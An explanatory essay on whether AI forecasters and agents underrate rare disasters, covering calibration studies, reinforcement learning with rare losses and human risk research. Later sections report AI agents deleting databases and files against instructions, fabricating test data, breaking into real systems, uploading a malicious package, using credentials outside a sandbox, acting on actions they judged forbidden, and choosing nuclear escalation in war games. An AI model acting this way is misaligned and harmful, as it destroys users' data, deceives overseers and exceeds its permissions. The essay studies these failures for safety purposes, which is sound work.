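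A vaguer hint avoids most of this difficulty. For the measles series, the researchers added one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease, without naming the disease, place or year. The correlation 20 weeks ahead rose from −0.50 to −0.08, but 12 weeks ahead it rose only from −0.49 to −0.39, so general knowledge about epidemics helped somewhat. A warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" didn't help with Covid, helped little with hyperinflation, and helped only partly with house prices.

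### What later training adds

Merrill and colleagues also compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each size comes as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and as an "instruct" model, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The researchers gave all four versions the numbers from the first 60 days of 100 simulated epidemics and had them continue each series.

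At 210 days, the instruct model's error was more than ten times its base version's on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller pair of models and 63% for the larger pair. This never happened for either pair on series that grew in a straight line. Even excluding the most extreme results, the larger instruct model's average error was about 36 quadrillion cases a day, in populations of at most a million people.

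Each instruct model starts from its base model and has the same knowledge of past epidemics, so missing data cannot explain the gap between them. The further training made the forecasts worse, but it combined several methods, and the test cannot show which was responsible. The base models also had larger errors at the larger size, so further training is not the only cause.

The other tests mostly used little or no step-by-step reasoning, which might have disadvantaged the newest models. But among the 11 models that reasoned before answering in the Freeciv test, the correlation was −0.56, at least as negative as for the whole group. Turning on extended reasoning for three of the most capable models also barely changed their long-range measles forecasts. Developers have since released considerably stronger models than Claude Opus 4.6, and the results may not hold for them.

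### When a model gives an event a 5% chance

All of these forecasts stopped at the 10% and 90% quantiles. Many disasters have a probability far below 10%, so the models' calibration at probabilities of 5% or less also matters.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to five models. All the outcomes became known after the models' training data ended. These are the results for events to which a model gave a probability below 10%:

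| Model | Number of events | Average stated probability | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 36% |

Unlikely events happened several times as often as the models predicted. Chance is a poor explanation even for the results of Claude, the best of the models. If its probabilities had been right and the events independent, seven or more of the 36 would have happened only about 0.3% of the time.

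The fifth model, GPT-5.2, gave only one event a probability below 10%. Nel had asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Its number was above 50% for 299 of the 300 questions, although only 40% of the events happened. Other models may sometimes have made the same mistake, which would mostly affect the high probabilities, because a model with high confidence in "no" would report a number near 100%.

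These underestimates of probability are not specific to disasters. The models were also too confident that likely events would happen. Of the 20 events to which Claude gave at least a 90% chance, only 14 happened. More than a quarter of the questions were about sport, while eight were about financial markets and nine about climate or weather.

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found a more favourable result on 1,367 Kalshi events. When OpenAI's o3 gave a probability below 10% or above 90%, it was almost always right. One likely reason for the difference is that these models received recent news and current market prices, while Nel's models had only the question and its description. Many of the questions were also easy. For example, a basketball championship produces one question per team, and all but one of the answers are "no".

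### Hedging, and a correction that can go too far

Other researchers have found that language models are underconfident. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system that searches the news and combines ten separate forecasts. They report that models move their answers towards 50%, for example giving 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%. They think the likely cause is training on human ratings. A model that does this would overestimate the probability of rare events.

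Alur and colleagues give the example of a model forecasting whether anyone would break the swimmer César Cielo's world record in the month from 21 July 2024. The model's reasoning included the fact that the record had lasted 14 years, which implied a 0.13% chance per week of someone breaking it, or about 0.6% for the month. Its forecast was 3%, which they regard as hedging. However, the Paris Olympics took place that month, so a probability well above the historical average was reasonable.

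To undo hedging, they move each forecast away from 50% by a method called Platt scaling. In their version, a forecast p becomes

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), with a = √3 ≈ 1.73.

This improved the system's Brier score from 0.114 to about 0.108, and the largest gains came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. The same formula has a drastic effect on small probabilities:

| Original forecast | After the correction |
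|---|---|
| 30% | 19% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.035%, or about 1 in 2,900 |

If the original 1% was right, the corrected forecast is nearly 30 times too low. But the expected Brier score worsens by less than 0.0001, so a developer who tuned the correction on that score would hardly notice the error. Evidence that models hedge in the middle of the probability range does not justify lowering a 1% forecast of disaster.

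The correction may not even help on average with a newer model. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that Platt scaling made the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster 1.7% worse. The forecaster's answers to related questions also often contradicted one another. The probabilities it gave to an event and to its opposite typically added up to about 20 percentage points more or less than 100%. Gaps of that size would be much larger than a 1% risk, though they may be smaller for questions with a nearly certain answer. A second model that read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions removed most of the contradictions and improved the Brier score by 9%.

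*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a more flexible correction that raises or lowers forecasts separately for each source of questions. This makes sense when events are common in one source and rare in another. But the correction has to be learned from past outcomes, so a calm record is still a problem for any source in which no disaster has happened yet.

### Where no good test exists

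No study described here shows whether language models are well calibrated on disasters with a probability of 1% or less. One obstacle is that testing this takes many forecasts. The calculation that gave 1,100 forecasts for telling 1% from 0.1% gives about 11,000 for telling 0.1% from 0.01%, and all of them must concern independent events. Past disasters could supply more cases, but the models' training text already describes how those turned out.

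Market prices are an imperfect substitute for outcomes. Bettors have long been drawn to longshots, which can distort the prices of unlikely events. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that pricing errors often concentrate at very low and very high probabilities, and that the bias can change as the outcome approaches. When a model disagrees with a market price of 2%, either or both may be wrong.

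For some disasters, there is nothing to check a model's estimate against. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

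Language models can clearly give a substantial probability to a catastrophe that has never happened. But that does not make the 10% estimate accurate, and agreement among the models adds little support. Nine-tenths of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' answers. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat an average of what people have written, including published surveys, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The estimate may therefore depend more on how much people write about the risk than on how large the risk is.

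A model that states a bad estimate may sometimes contain a better one. A probe is a small statistical model that reads a network's internal activity. On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model for forecasting, probes gave much better calibrated probabilities than the model's written answers. They also showed that its forecast was largely fixed before it began to reason, which would fit the Brazilian example, where the written doubt hardly affected the number. However, these results concern ordinary forecasts, and training a probe requires known outcomes, which are scarce for rare disasters.

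Evaluators could use simulated worlds to measure calibration on rare events directly. They could restart a saved Freeciv game 10,000 times, count how often a civilisation collapses, and compare that share with a language model's probability estimate. *ForecastBench-Sim* already allows evaluators to change a saved game and compare what follows. The result would apply to disasters in the game, and a model might be better or worse calibrated on real disasters, about which it has far more training text.

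## How does an agent learn about disasters that almost never happen in training?

The models described so far learned from records that people had collected for them. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes its own record. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that it repeats well-rewarded actions more often. Many methods keep an estimate Q of each action's value and update it after every try:

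Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the reward and α, the learning rate, determines how far one result moves the estimate. If α is 1/n on the nth try, Q is the average reward so far. When an action affects later rewards too, the method adds an estimate of them to r.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 every time but also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss of 100,000. Its true average reward is 1 − 10 = −9, so an agent should prefer to do nothing. In 90% of training runs with 1,000 tries each, however, the loss never occurs (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905), and the agent values the action at +1. In most of the other runs, the loss occurs once, and the agent values the action at −99. Like the observed frequency of crises, the estimate is right on average over all runs but usually understates the risk. A developer who trains ten agents and keeps the one with the highest reward will almost certainly keep one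 that never experienced the loss. If users then have it take the action a million times, they can expect about 100 disasters and a net loss of 9 million.

Training has to be very long to prevent this. An agent must try the action about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the loss once. The action would be worth taking if the loss happened less than once in 100,000 tries, but by the rule of three, showing that would take 300,000 tries without a loss.

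Feedback after the first disaster may not help if the agent plans with a faulty model of the world. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the agent's cost budget is 0. If the model's data never included the unsafe event, the model predicts no cost for either action, and the agent picks the unsafe one. When the real costs occur, the training method raises β, the weight on predicted cost. But the agent is comparing 1 − β × 0 for the unsafe action with 0 − β × 0 for the safe one, so it keeps choosing the unsafe action however large β becomes, and would switch only if the cost model improved.

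### Losses that training makes smaller

Some agents underestimate a disaster because training penalizes it too lightly. Simulators usually restart after a failure. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays upright, and a fall ends the episode. The agent therefore loses only the rewards left in that episode. If the disaster in the example merely ended an episode of at most 1,000 steps, the agent would lose at most 999, or about 0.1 per try on average, and the action would be worth taking. That estimate is correct for the simulator, so more practice there would not change it.

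Developers also clip rewards to a range such as −1 to 1, because very large values can destabilise training. DeepMind did this with its 2015 agent for Atari video games. With clipping, the loss of 100,000 counts as −1, and the action's average reward becomes 0.9998. Even an agent that had encountered the loss a thousand times would prefer the action to doing nothing. In both cases the problem is the reward, so adding disasters to the training data would not fix it.

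### Forgetting

An agent can also experience a disaster and later forget what it learned. Many methods keep the learning rate fixed, so the influence of old results fades. With a rate of 0.01, one loss cuts the estimate in the example from 1 to −999. Each later safe try closes 1% of the remaining gap between the estimate and 1, and after 688 of them the estimate is above zero again.

A neural network can also learn to avoid a disaster and later forget, as *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows with a simple game. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward is the player's position, so it increases to the right, but going past either edge ends the episode. The best policy is to go left above a certain point and right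 below it. A deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate Q, soon learned to avoid falling. With further training, it gradually shifted to always moving right and fell again.

Such a network trains on stored past experience, often only the most recent part. Once the agent stops falling, falls disappear from a store that keeps only recent experience and become a tiny share of one that keeps everything. The agent's success leaves it with few or no falls to learn from, so it learns only that higher ground brings more reward.

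Training more often on the failures did not help, so scarce examples were not the whole problem. Lipton and colleagues had success with a second network, the "fear model", which learned from equal numbers of safe states and states shortly before a failure. They subtracted its estimate of the danger, multiplied by a constant, from the value of each move. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the warning had to cover the last 20 moves before a failure, because five moves were too few to recover. In the Atari game Seaquest, however, agents with a fear model scored more points but lost lives about as often as before. A fear model also needs examples of failures before it can predict them.

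*Trial without Error* (2017) describes similar forgetting in the video game Pong. An overseer blocked catastrophic actions, but the agent still attempted them about once in 100,000 frames, or once in 100 episodes. The rate fell only when the researchers switched learning off, which points to forgetting as the cause rather than the randomness in how the agent chose its actions.

### Showing the disaster more often

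In a simulator, developers can make a rare event common and then correct for the change. The correction, called importance sampling, multiplies each result by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. Suppose the simulator in the example produces the disaster on half of all tries. A disaster has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 and counts as about −20, while a safe try has a weight of almost 2 and counts as about +2. The average of −20 and +2 is −9, the true value. After 1,000 tries, the typical error is about 0.35, compared with about 32 under ordinary sampling.

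Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, used this method to estimate the value of a policy for running a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. The network had no spare routes, so a single broken link cut off some traffic and brought a large penalty. Each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm adjusted the simulated failure rate to reduce the error in its estimates, and ended up with each link failing about every 54 days. Its estimate stabilized quickly, while the standard method's fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure.

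Frank and colleagues had to give the algorithm the true failure rate, because the weights depend on it. The method can therefore make up for a shortage of examples only when the probability of failure is known. An engineer may know how often cables break, but a lender whose records cover only a calm period does not know how often house prices crash.

It also requires someone to identify the rare event in advance. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) removed that requirement in *OFFER* with a method that searches for the simulator settings that matter most to learning. They tested it on a standard task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted, which changed when the car should reverse, and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. If the car does equally badly in both kinds of episode, the rare kind accounts for about 91% of the expected penalty.

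Averaged over 48 runs, an agent trained with ordinary sampling improved in normal episodes but made almost no progress on its overall penalty. The new method automatically raised the share of rare episodes to about 80%, and its agents learned to handle them. They improved more slowly in normal episodes, but the trade-off was worthwhile here. In a second version, the agent had no information about which kind of episode it was in and needed one policy for both. The share of rare episodes then rose to about 90%, and the method's agents soon caught up in normal episodes too, because the skills they learned in rare episodes also helped there. However, the simulator could already produce the shifted landscape, and the method could not have found a disaster that the simulator's designers left out.

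Some recent work extrapolates from large losses to larger ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, train agents to reduce expected shortfall, the average of the worst losses. At the 99.9% level, only one try in 1,000 counts towards that average, so they fit an extreme value distribution to a larger set of bad results. They report that this is a practical way to hedge against rare, extreme market movements. This method cannot help with the 1-in-10,000 action, because its safe tries all yield exactly 1, so there are no smaller losses to extrapolate from.

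### People who read the odds and people who try their luck

People have a similar difficulty. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found that people who learned the odds of a gamble by trying it acted as if small probabilities were smaller than they are. Under prospect theory, the standard account of how people choose between gambles, people who read a description of the odds do the opposite.

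They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, and then chose one to play for real money. Each student faced three of six problems, including these:

| First option, or second option | Chose the first after reading | Chose the first after sampling |
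|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if sampling makes people underweight the rare event. In the second row, which shows the problem most like a disaster, twice as many students accepted a 10% chance of a large loss when they had learned about it by sampling.

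Small samples explain much of the gap. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the second problem in the table, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

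Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that sampling error explains almost the entire gap. When they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen, most choices agreed with prospect theory. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students, who also estimated the probabilities. These estimates closely matched the frequencies the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. When prospect theory was applied to the true probabilities, 60% of choices violated it, but 63% agreed with it when it was applied to the students' own estimates. If Fox and Hadar are right, the students reasoned normally from unrepresentative data, as an agent does after 1,000 safe tries.

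But 63% agreement means there may be other causes, and Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that underweighting goes beyond sampling error. Experiments with many rounds of feedback support this. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people choose 100 times between nothing and a gamble that paid 1 with a 90% chance and otherwise lost 10, and showed them both results after each round. The gamble loses 0.1 on average, yet people took it 71% of the time. They chose the option with the better average so far in only 46% of rounds, so an unlucky sample cannot be the main reason. The stakes were low, though.

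### From description to experience in language models

A language model first reads descriptions of disasters and may then learn from experience through reinforcement learning. The research on people suggests that the second stage could weaken what the first one taught. Suppose a model has learned the correct value of −9 for the action in the example from reading, but still tries the action during reinforcement learning. With a learning rate of 0.01, 230 safe tries would raise its estimate above zero, and the chance that 230 tries are all safe is 98%. Someone who remembered the stated odds of 1 in 10,000 would hardly change their mind after so few tries. This calculation only illustrates the risk, because a language model does not store one number per action.

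Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how the two stages interact. They trained small language models on records of puzzle games played by someone who reasoned perfectly from known odds, then applied reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the models hedged between options, as the player in the records had. Reinforcement learning turned the hedging into firm decisions in whichever direction the reward favoured.

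In one experiment, when the right action was rare, a training run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action won, and about 35 such groups gave an even chance. If a disaster is so rare that a precaution against it wins in only one group out of 10,000, an even chance of learning the precaution would take about 350,000 groups. This is a rough estimate, because the threshold depends on the model and the training settings, and the experiment did not involve rare disasters.

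Two studies gave already trained language models experience through the prompt, without further training. Horowitz and Plonsky gave the 100-round gamble to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models took it 74–90% of the time, more often than people did. After losing 10, they avoided the gamble for one round and then mostly went back to it. This happened even when every prompt listed all the earlier results, so a lack of data doesn't explain it.

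Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models, some of them newer, on single choices. The prompt gave either the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. In both cases, the leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, chose almost as if they were maximizing the average payoff. Conversational models' choices differed much more between the two formats, but most of these models overweighted small probabilities when they saw past payoffs. Horowitz and Plonsky found the opposite, though in a different task; Ge and colleagues' models made one choice from a finished list and received no feedback. The study used only three pairs of gambles, with odds such as 70% and 30%, so it is weak evidence about events as rare as 1 in 10,000. Neither study tests whether a long run of safe experience in training leads a model to give too little weight to a danger it has read about.

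### The hot stove effect

Learning from experience can also make an agent too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids all stoves, even cold ones. They use it to explain why people and organisations avoid risk and resist change, which others had attributed to temperament. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, while a learner who underrates one avoids it and never finds out. He extends the argument to learners who choose the underrated option less often but don't avoid it entirely.

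If the rare loss in the example is 1,000 instead of 100,000, the action is a good one, worth 0.9 on average. But if the loss comes on the kth try, the average so far drops to 1 − 1,000/k, which is below zero for any k under 1,000. An agent that always picks the option with the higher average will then do nothing forever. This happens in about 9.5% of runs. In the rest, the agent slightly overrates the action.

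With the original loss of 100,000, agents that experience it early are right to stop taking the action. The agents that still take the action have not yet experienced the loss, and they all value the action at +1. Agents therefore neglect very rare losses much more often than they are too cautious about them.

An agent that sees what the avoided option would have yielded, as Horowitz and Plonsky's players did, can correct either error without taking the action. Otherwise it has to try the action again, which can lead to large losses. After one loss of 1,000, it would need about 3,000 tries without another to show that such losses are rare enough for the action to be worthwhile. If they actually happen once in 100 tries, the agent would lose 27,000 on average over those 3,000 tries.

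## Do AI agents underrate the harm their own actions can do?

An AI agent that runs commands or moves money can cause a disaster as well as describe one. The argument that missing data makes such agents dangerous has three premises:

1. An agent's training contains no catastrophe that the agent caused.
2. What the agent has read about catastrophes does not fill the gap when it acts.
3. The agent's choices depend on its estimate of harm.

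Suppose finishing a task is worth $10 to a user, and losing a database would cost $100,000. A shortcut that might delete the database is worth taking only if the chance of losing it is below 1 in 10,000. If the true chance is 5%, an agent that estimates it at one in a million will go ahead because its estimate is wrong. An agent that correctly estimates 5% and still goes ahead has a different fault. It may be under pressure to finish the task, or it may not weigh the harm at all. An agent may also misunderstand the situation, for example by mistaking a live database for a test copy. Any of these faults can lead to the same loss, so the damage alone rarely shows which one caused it.

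### Deleted databases and files

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code after nine days, and came back to find that it had erased a database of business contacts. The AI Incident Database's entry *Replit* adds that he had reportedly told it repeatedly not to make changes, and that it also produced fake data and test results. If the agent had followed those instructions, it would have left the database alone however it judged the risk, so a low estimate of harm cannot be the whole explanation.

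The agent apologised for "a catastrophic failure on my part", according to Nolan (2025) in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. It also wrote that it had "panicked" and that recovery was impossible, according to SFist (2025). But The Stack found that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, and Replit did recover the data. The agent therefore overstated the harm afterwards, but that doesn't show how much harm it had expected beforehand. Its apology doesn't show this either, because a language model can write a plausible apology for an act without any record of what led to it. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that such apologies are not evidence of anything.

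A year later, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar losses. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) describes how Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a live database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. In every reported case, the user had given the model full access without a sandbox, which isolates an agent's commands from the rest of the computer.

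Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said the files were lost when the model tried to redirect HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's files, to a temporary folder and then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake. If so, the model correctly classed deleting a temporary folder as harmless but was wrong about which folder it was deleting. It may still have underestimated the chance of such a mistake, since a single command to check the location would have prevented the loss. Lemos's case seems different because, if Sol itself called the tests destructive, it had identified that they would destroy data and may have missed only that the database was live.

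OpenAI had warned of such behaviour in its system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. In simulated use, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions, a category that includes deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. In a passage quoted by nocode.tech's *Vibe Coding*, OpenAI attributed this to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to reading instructions too permissively. Both causes have more to do with the pressure to finish a task and the limits of permission than with estimating harm. The users' reports don't show whether the agents underrated the harm. They also give no accident rate, because nobody has counted the similar sessions in which nothing went wrong.

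### Real systems mistaken for simulations

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real. It also found recurring recklessness, its term for Claude's willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software.

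An agent can underestimate harm just by misreading its situation. The expected damage is the chance that the systems are real multiplied by the damage if they are. An agent that puts that chance at 0.1% when it is 50% underestimates the expected damage by a factor of 500, even if it knows exactly what a malicious package can do. Missing data might contribute to this error, since an agent trained almost entirely in simulations has a calm record in which its actions have hardly ever affected anything real. However, the false instructions explain more simply why Claude began with the wrong belief, and Anthropic's findings do not show that training caused it to ignore the later evidence.

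A similar problem arose in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately switched on internet access. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released versions, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

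### Is harm missing from training?

After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This supports the premise that agents have not caused real catastrophes in training, at least over the internet. It says little about simulated damage, which can teach an agent just as much if the reward reflects it. (Reward training can also hide a rare loss that the simulator does contain, by resetting after failures or clipping large penalties.)

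Developers have begun to add simulated damage to training. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to try to destroy data when they encountered a user's edits. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. On OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, the score rose from 0.76 for the previous version to 0.88, according to figures listed by OwnYourAI. If the score is the share of cases in which the model avoided damage, the failure rate fell by half.

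The missing-data explanation predicts this result. But the same result would also follow if the model had learned a rule, "leave the user's edits alone", without getting better at predicting what happens when it breaks the rule. OpenAI also added a prompt to its coding tool that instructs the model to ask about conflicting edits.

Anthropic's tests show large improvements too. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two tests of destructive behaviour. One places the model in a simulated production system, and *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, gives the failure rates. The other starts from real sessions in which a Claude model had deleted files or stopped other people's jobs without permission. *Claude Code*, from the same set of notes, explains that researchers cut each session just before the destructive act, let a model continue from there, and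 had another model judge whether the next action was destructive. The situations are realistic, but a model had already acted destructively in each of them, so this test's failure rate is not the rate in everyday work.

For newer models, Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often each one used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox:

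| Test | Results, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: score for avoiding destructive actions (higher is better) | GPT-5-Codex 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88 |
| Anthropic: failures on a simulated production system | Opus 4.5 25.0%, Opus 4.6 8.2%, Mythos Preview 0.8% |
| Anthropic: use of passwords or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5 39%, Opus 5.5 3.3%, Mythos 5.2 3.1% |

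Progress on one test does not guarantee safety on another. Mythos Preview's 0.8% result came only months before its successor, Mythos 5, affected real organisations in a fifth of the British runs. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Developers can learn from their own record. After the break-ins became known, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that by November Anthropic's system card had a section on the tendency to publish harmful content in public package libraries. The tests therefore now cover the PyPI incident, but they could still miss a different kind of accident.

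### Does an agent notice the danger?

An agent may have been trained on thousands of accounts of lost data and still fail to connect them with the command it is about to run. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice the risks of their own actions. They took 157 recorded tasks in which an agent could do unintended harm, stopped each at a critical decision, and had a model write the agent's next thought and action. They then altered the tasks to make 1,249 test cases. In one task, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and monitoring intensive-care patients in an altered one.

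Some cases offered a safe way to do what the user asked. In others, doing it at all would cause the harm, so the agent had to stop, ask or suggest something else. Three language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the answers of 20 models. These are the shares of unsafe actions:

| | Leading models | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| A safe way exists | 5–7% | 12–22% |
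| No safe way exists | 27–40% | 58–83% |

In the most common path to an unsafe action, the agent did not recognise the risk in its reasoning and then did what the user had asked. This supports the premise that reading does not fill the gap. Shang and colleagues also cite Tang and colleagues, who found earlier that agents can know about a risk in general without recognising it in a particular task. Similarly, language models can leave facts out of their forecasts that they state correctly when asked.

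Even when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, explicitly described a future harm, its answer still led to an unsafe action about half the time. For the leading models, recognising the risk usually went with safer behaviour, but this is only a correlation, and the ratings behind it were shaky. The judges agreed with people on 79% of sampled safety ratings and only 68% of sampled risk-recognition ratings.

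Shang and colleagues also found that removing human review before an action takes effect made agents unsafe in 45 of the 86 cases where they had acted safely in the original task. Agents that estimate harm and act on the estimate should become more cautious without review, because nobody can catch their mistakes. Increasing the number of people or systems affected made 14 of 78 safe cases unsafe. Some of these changes may be a response to permission. In one example, the user had approved the sharing of customers' personal data in advance and then become unavailable, and models that had previously held back went ahead, although the data were the same.

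Neither *AURA-Eval* nor *The Shadow Self* (2026) can show whether an agent's estimate of a risk was too low. *AURA-Eval* grades what an agent writes about a risk, so an agent that writes "this could cut off the patient monitor" gets the top rating for recognition whether it puts the chance at 90% or 0.1%. *The Shadow Self* takes a simpler approach, counting the risky actions an agent considered and the ones it took.

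### Judging an action unsafe and choosing it anyway

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model's safety judgments control its choices. Three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, were given scenarios in which a tool would work but a stated policy forbade its use. In one version the model labelled the action "allow" or "block", and in the other it chose its next action. All three models sometimes correctly labelled an action "block" but still preferred it to the alternatives.

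Information about which actions were forbidden was still present in the tested models' internal activity when they chose what to do, so the problem does not appear to be that this information had faded. Chen and colleagues trained a probe to tell forbidden actions from permitted ones using a model's internal activity while it was judging, then applied the probe unchanged to the activity while it was choosing. The best scores were 0.88 for Qwen, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.76 for Mistral, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

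They then altered the models' internal activity. Pushing it in one direction made a model much more likely to answer "block" but hardly changed which action it preferred. The effect on that preference was 1–4% of the effect of an equally strong push designed to change it. Correcting how these models judge an action would therefore barely affect whether they took it. This contradicts the premise that their choices depend on estimates of harm.

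With Mistral, however, changing the model's internal state had almost no effect on its later choice as long as its written verdict stayed the same, but the choice shifted strongly when the verdict changed between "allow" and "block". Making a model write down a judgment may therefore affect its choices more than improving a judgment it never writes. The study is limited because "unsafe" meant only that an action broke a stated policy, with no probability or size of harm attached, and because the models are much weaker than the leading ones.

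Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 provides similar evidence from a stronger model. It reports that Mythos 5 sometimes acts destructively while internally aware that the action is transgressive. Underestimating harm does not explain this behavior well, although an agent can know that an action breaks a rule and still underestimate the damage it will do.

### Escalation in nuclear war games

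War games test choices with far higher hypothetical stakes. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models chose actions on an escalation scale where 1,000 was a full strategic nuclear exchange. An accident rule could move a chosen action up the scale, so a model that picked an extreme action also risked a worse one.

All three models made nuclear threats. Claude never went above 850 on the escalation scale, where 1,000 is full nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game played under a deadline. Two of those games ended in full nuclear war because the accident rule raised its choices of 950 and 725 to 1,000.

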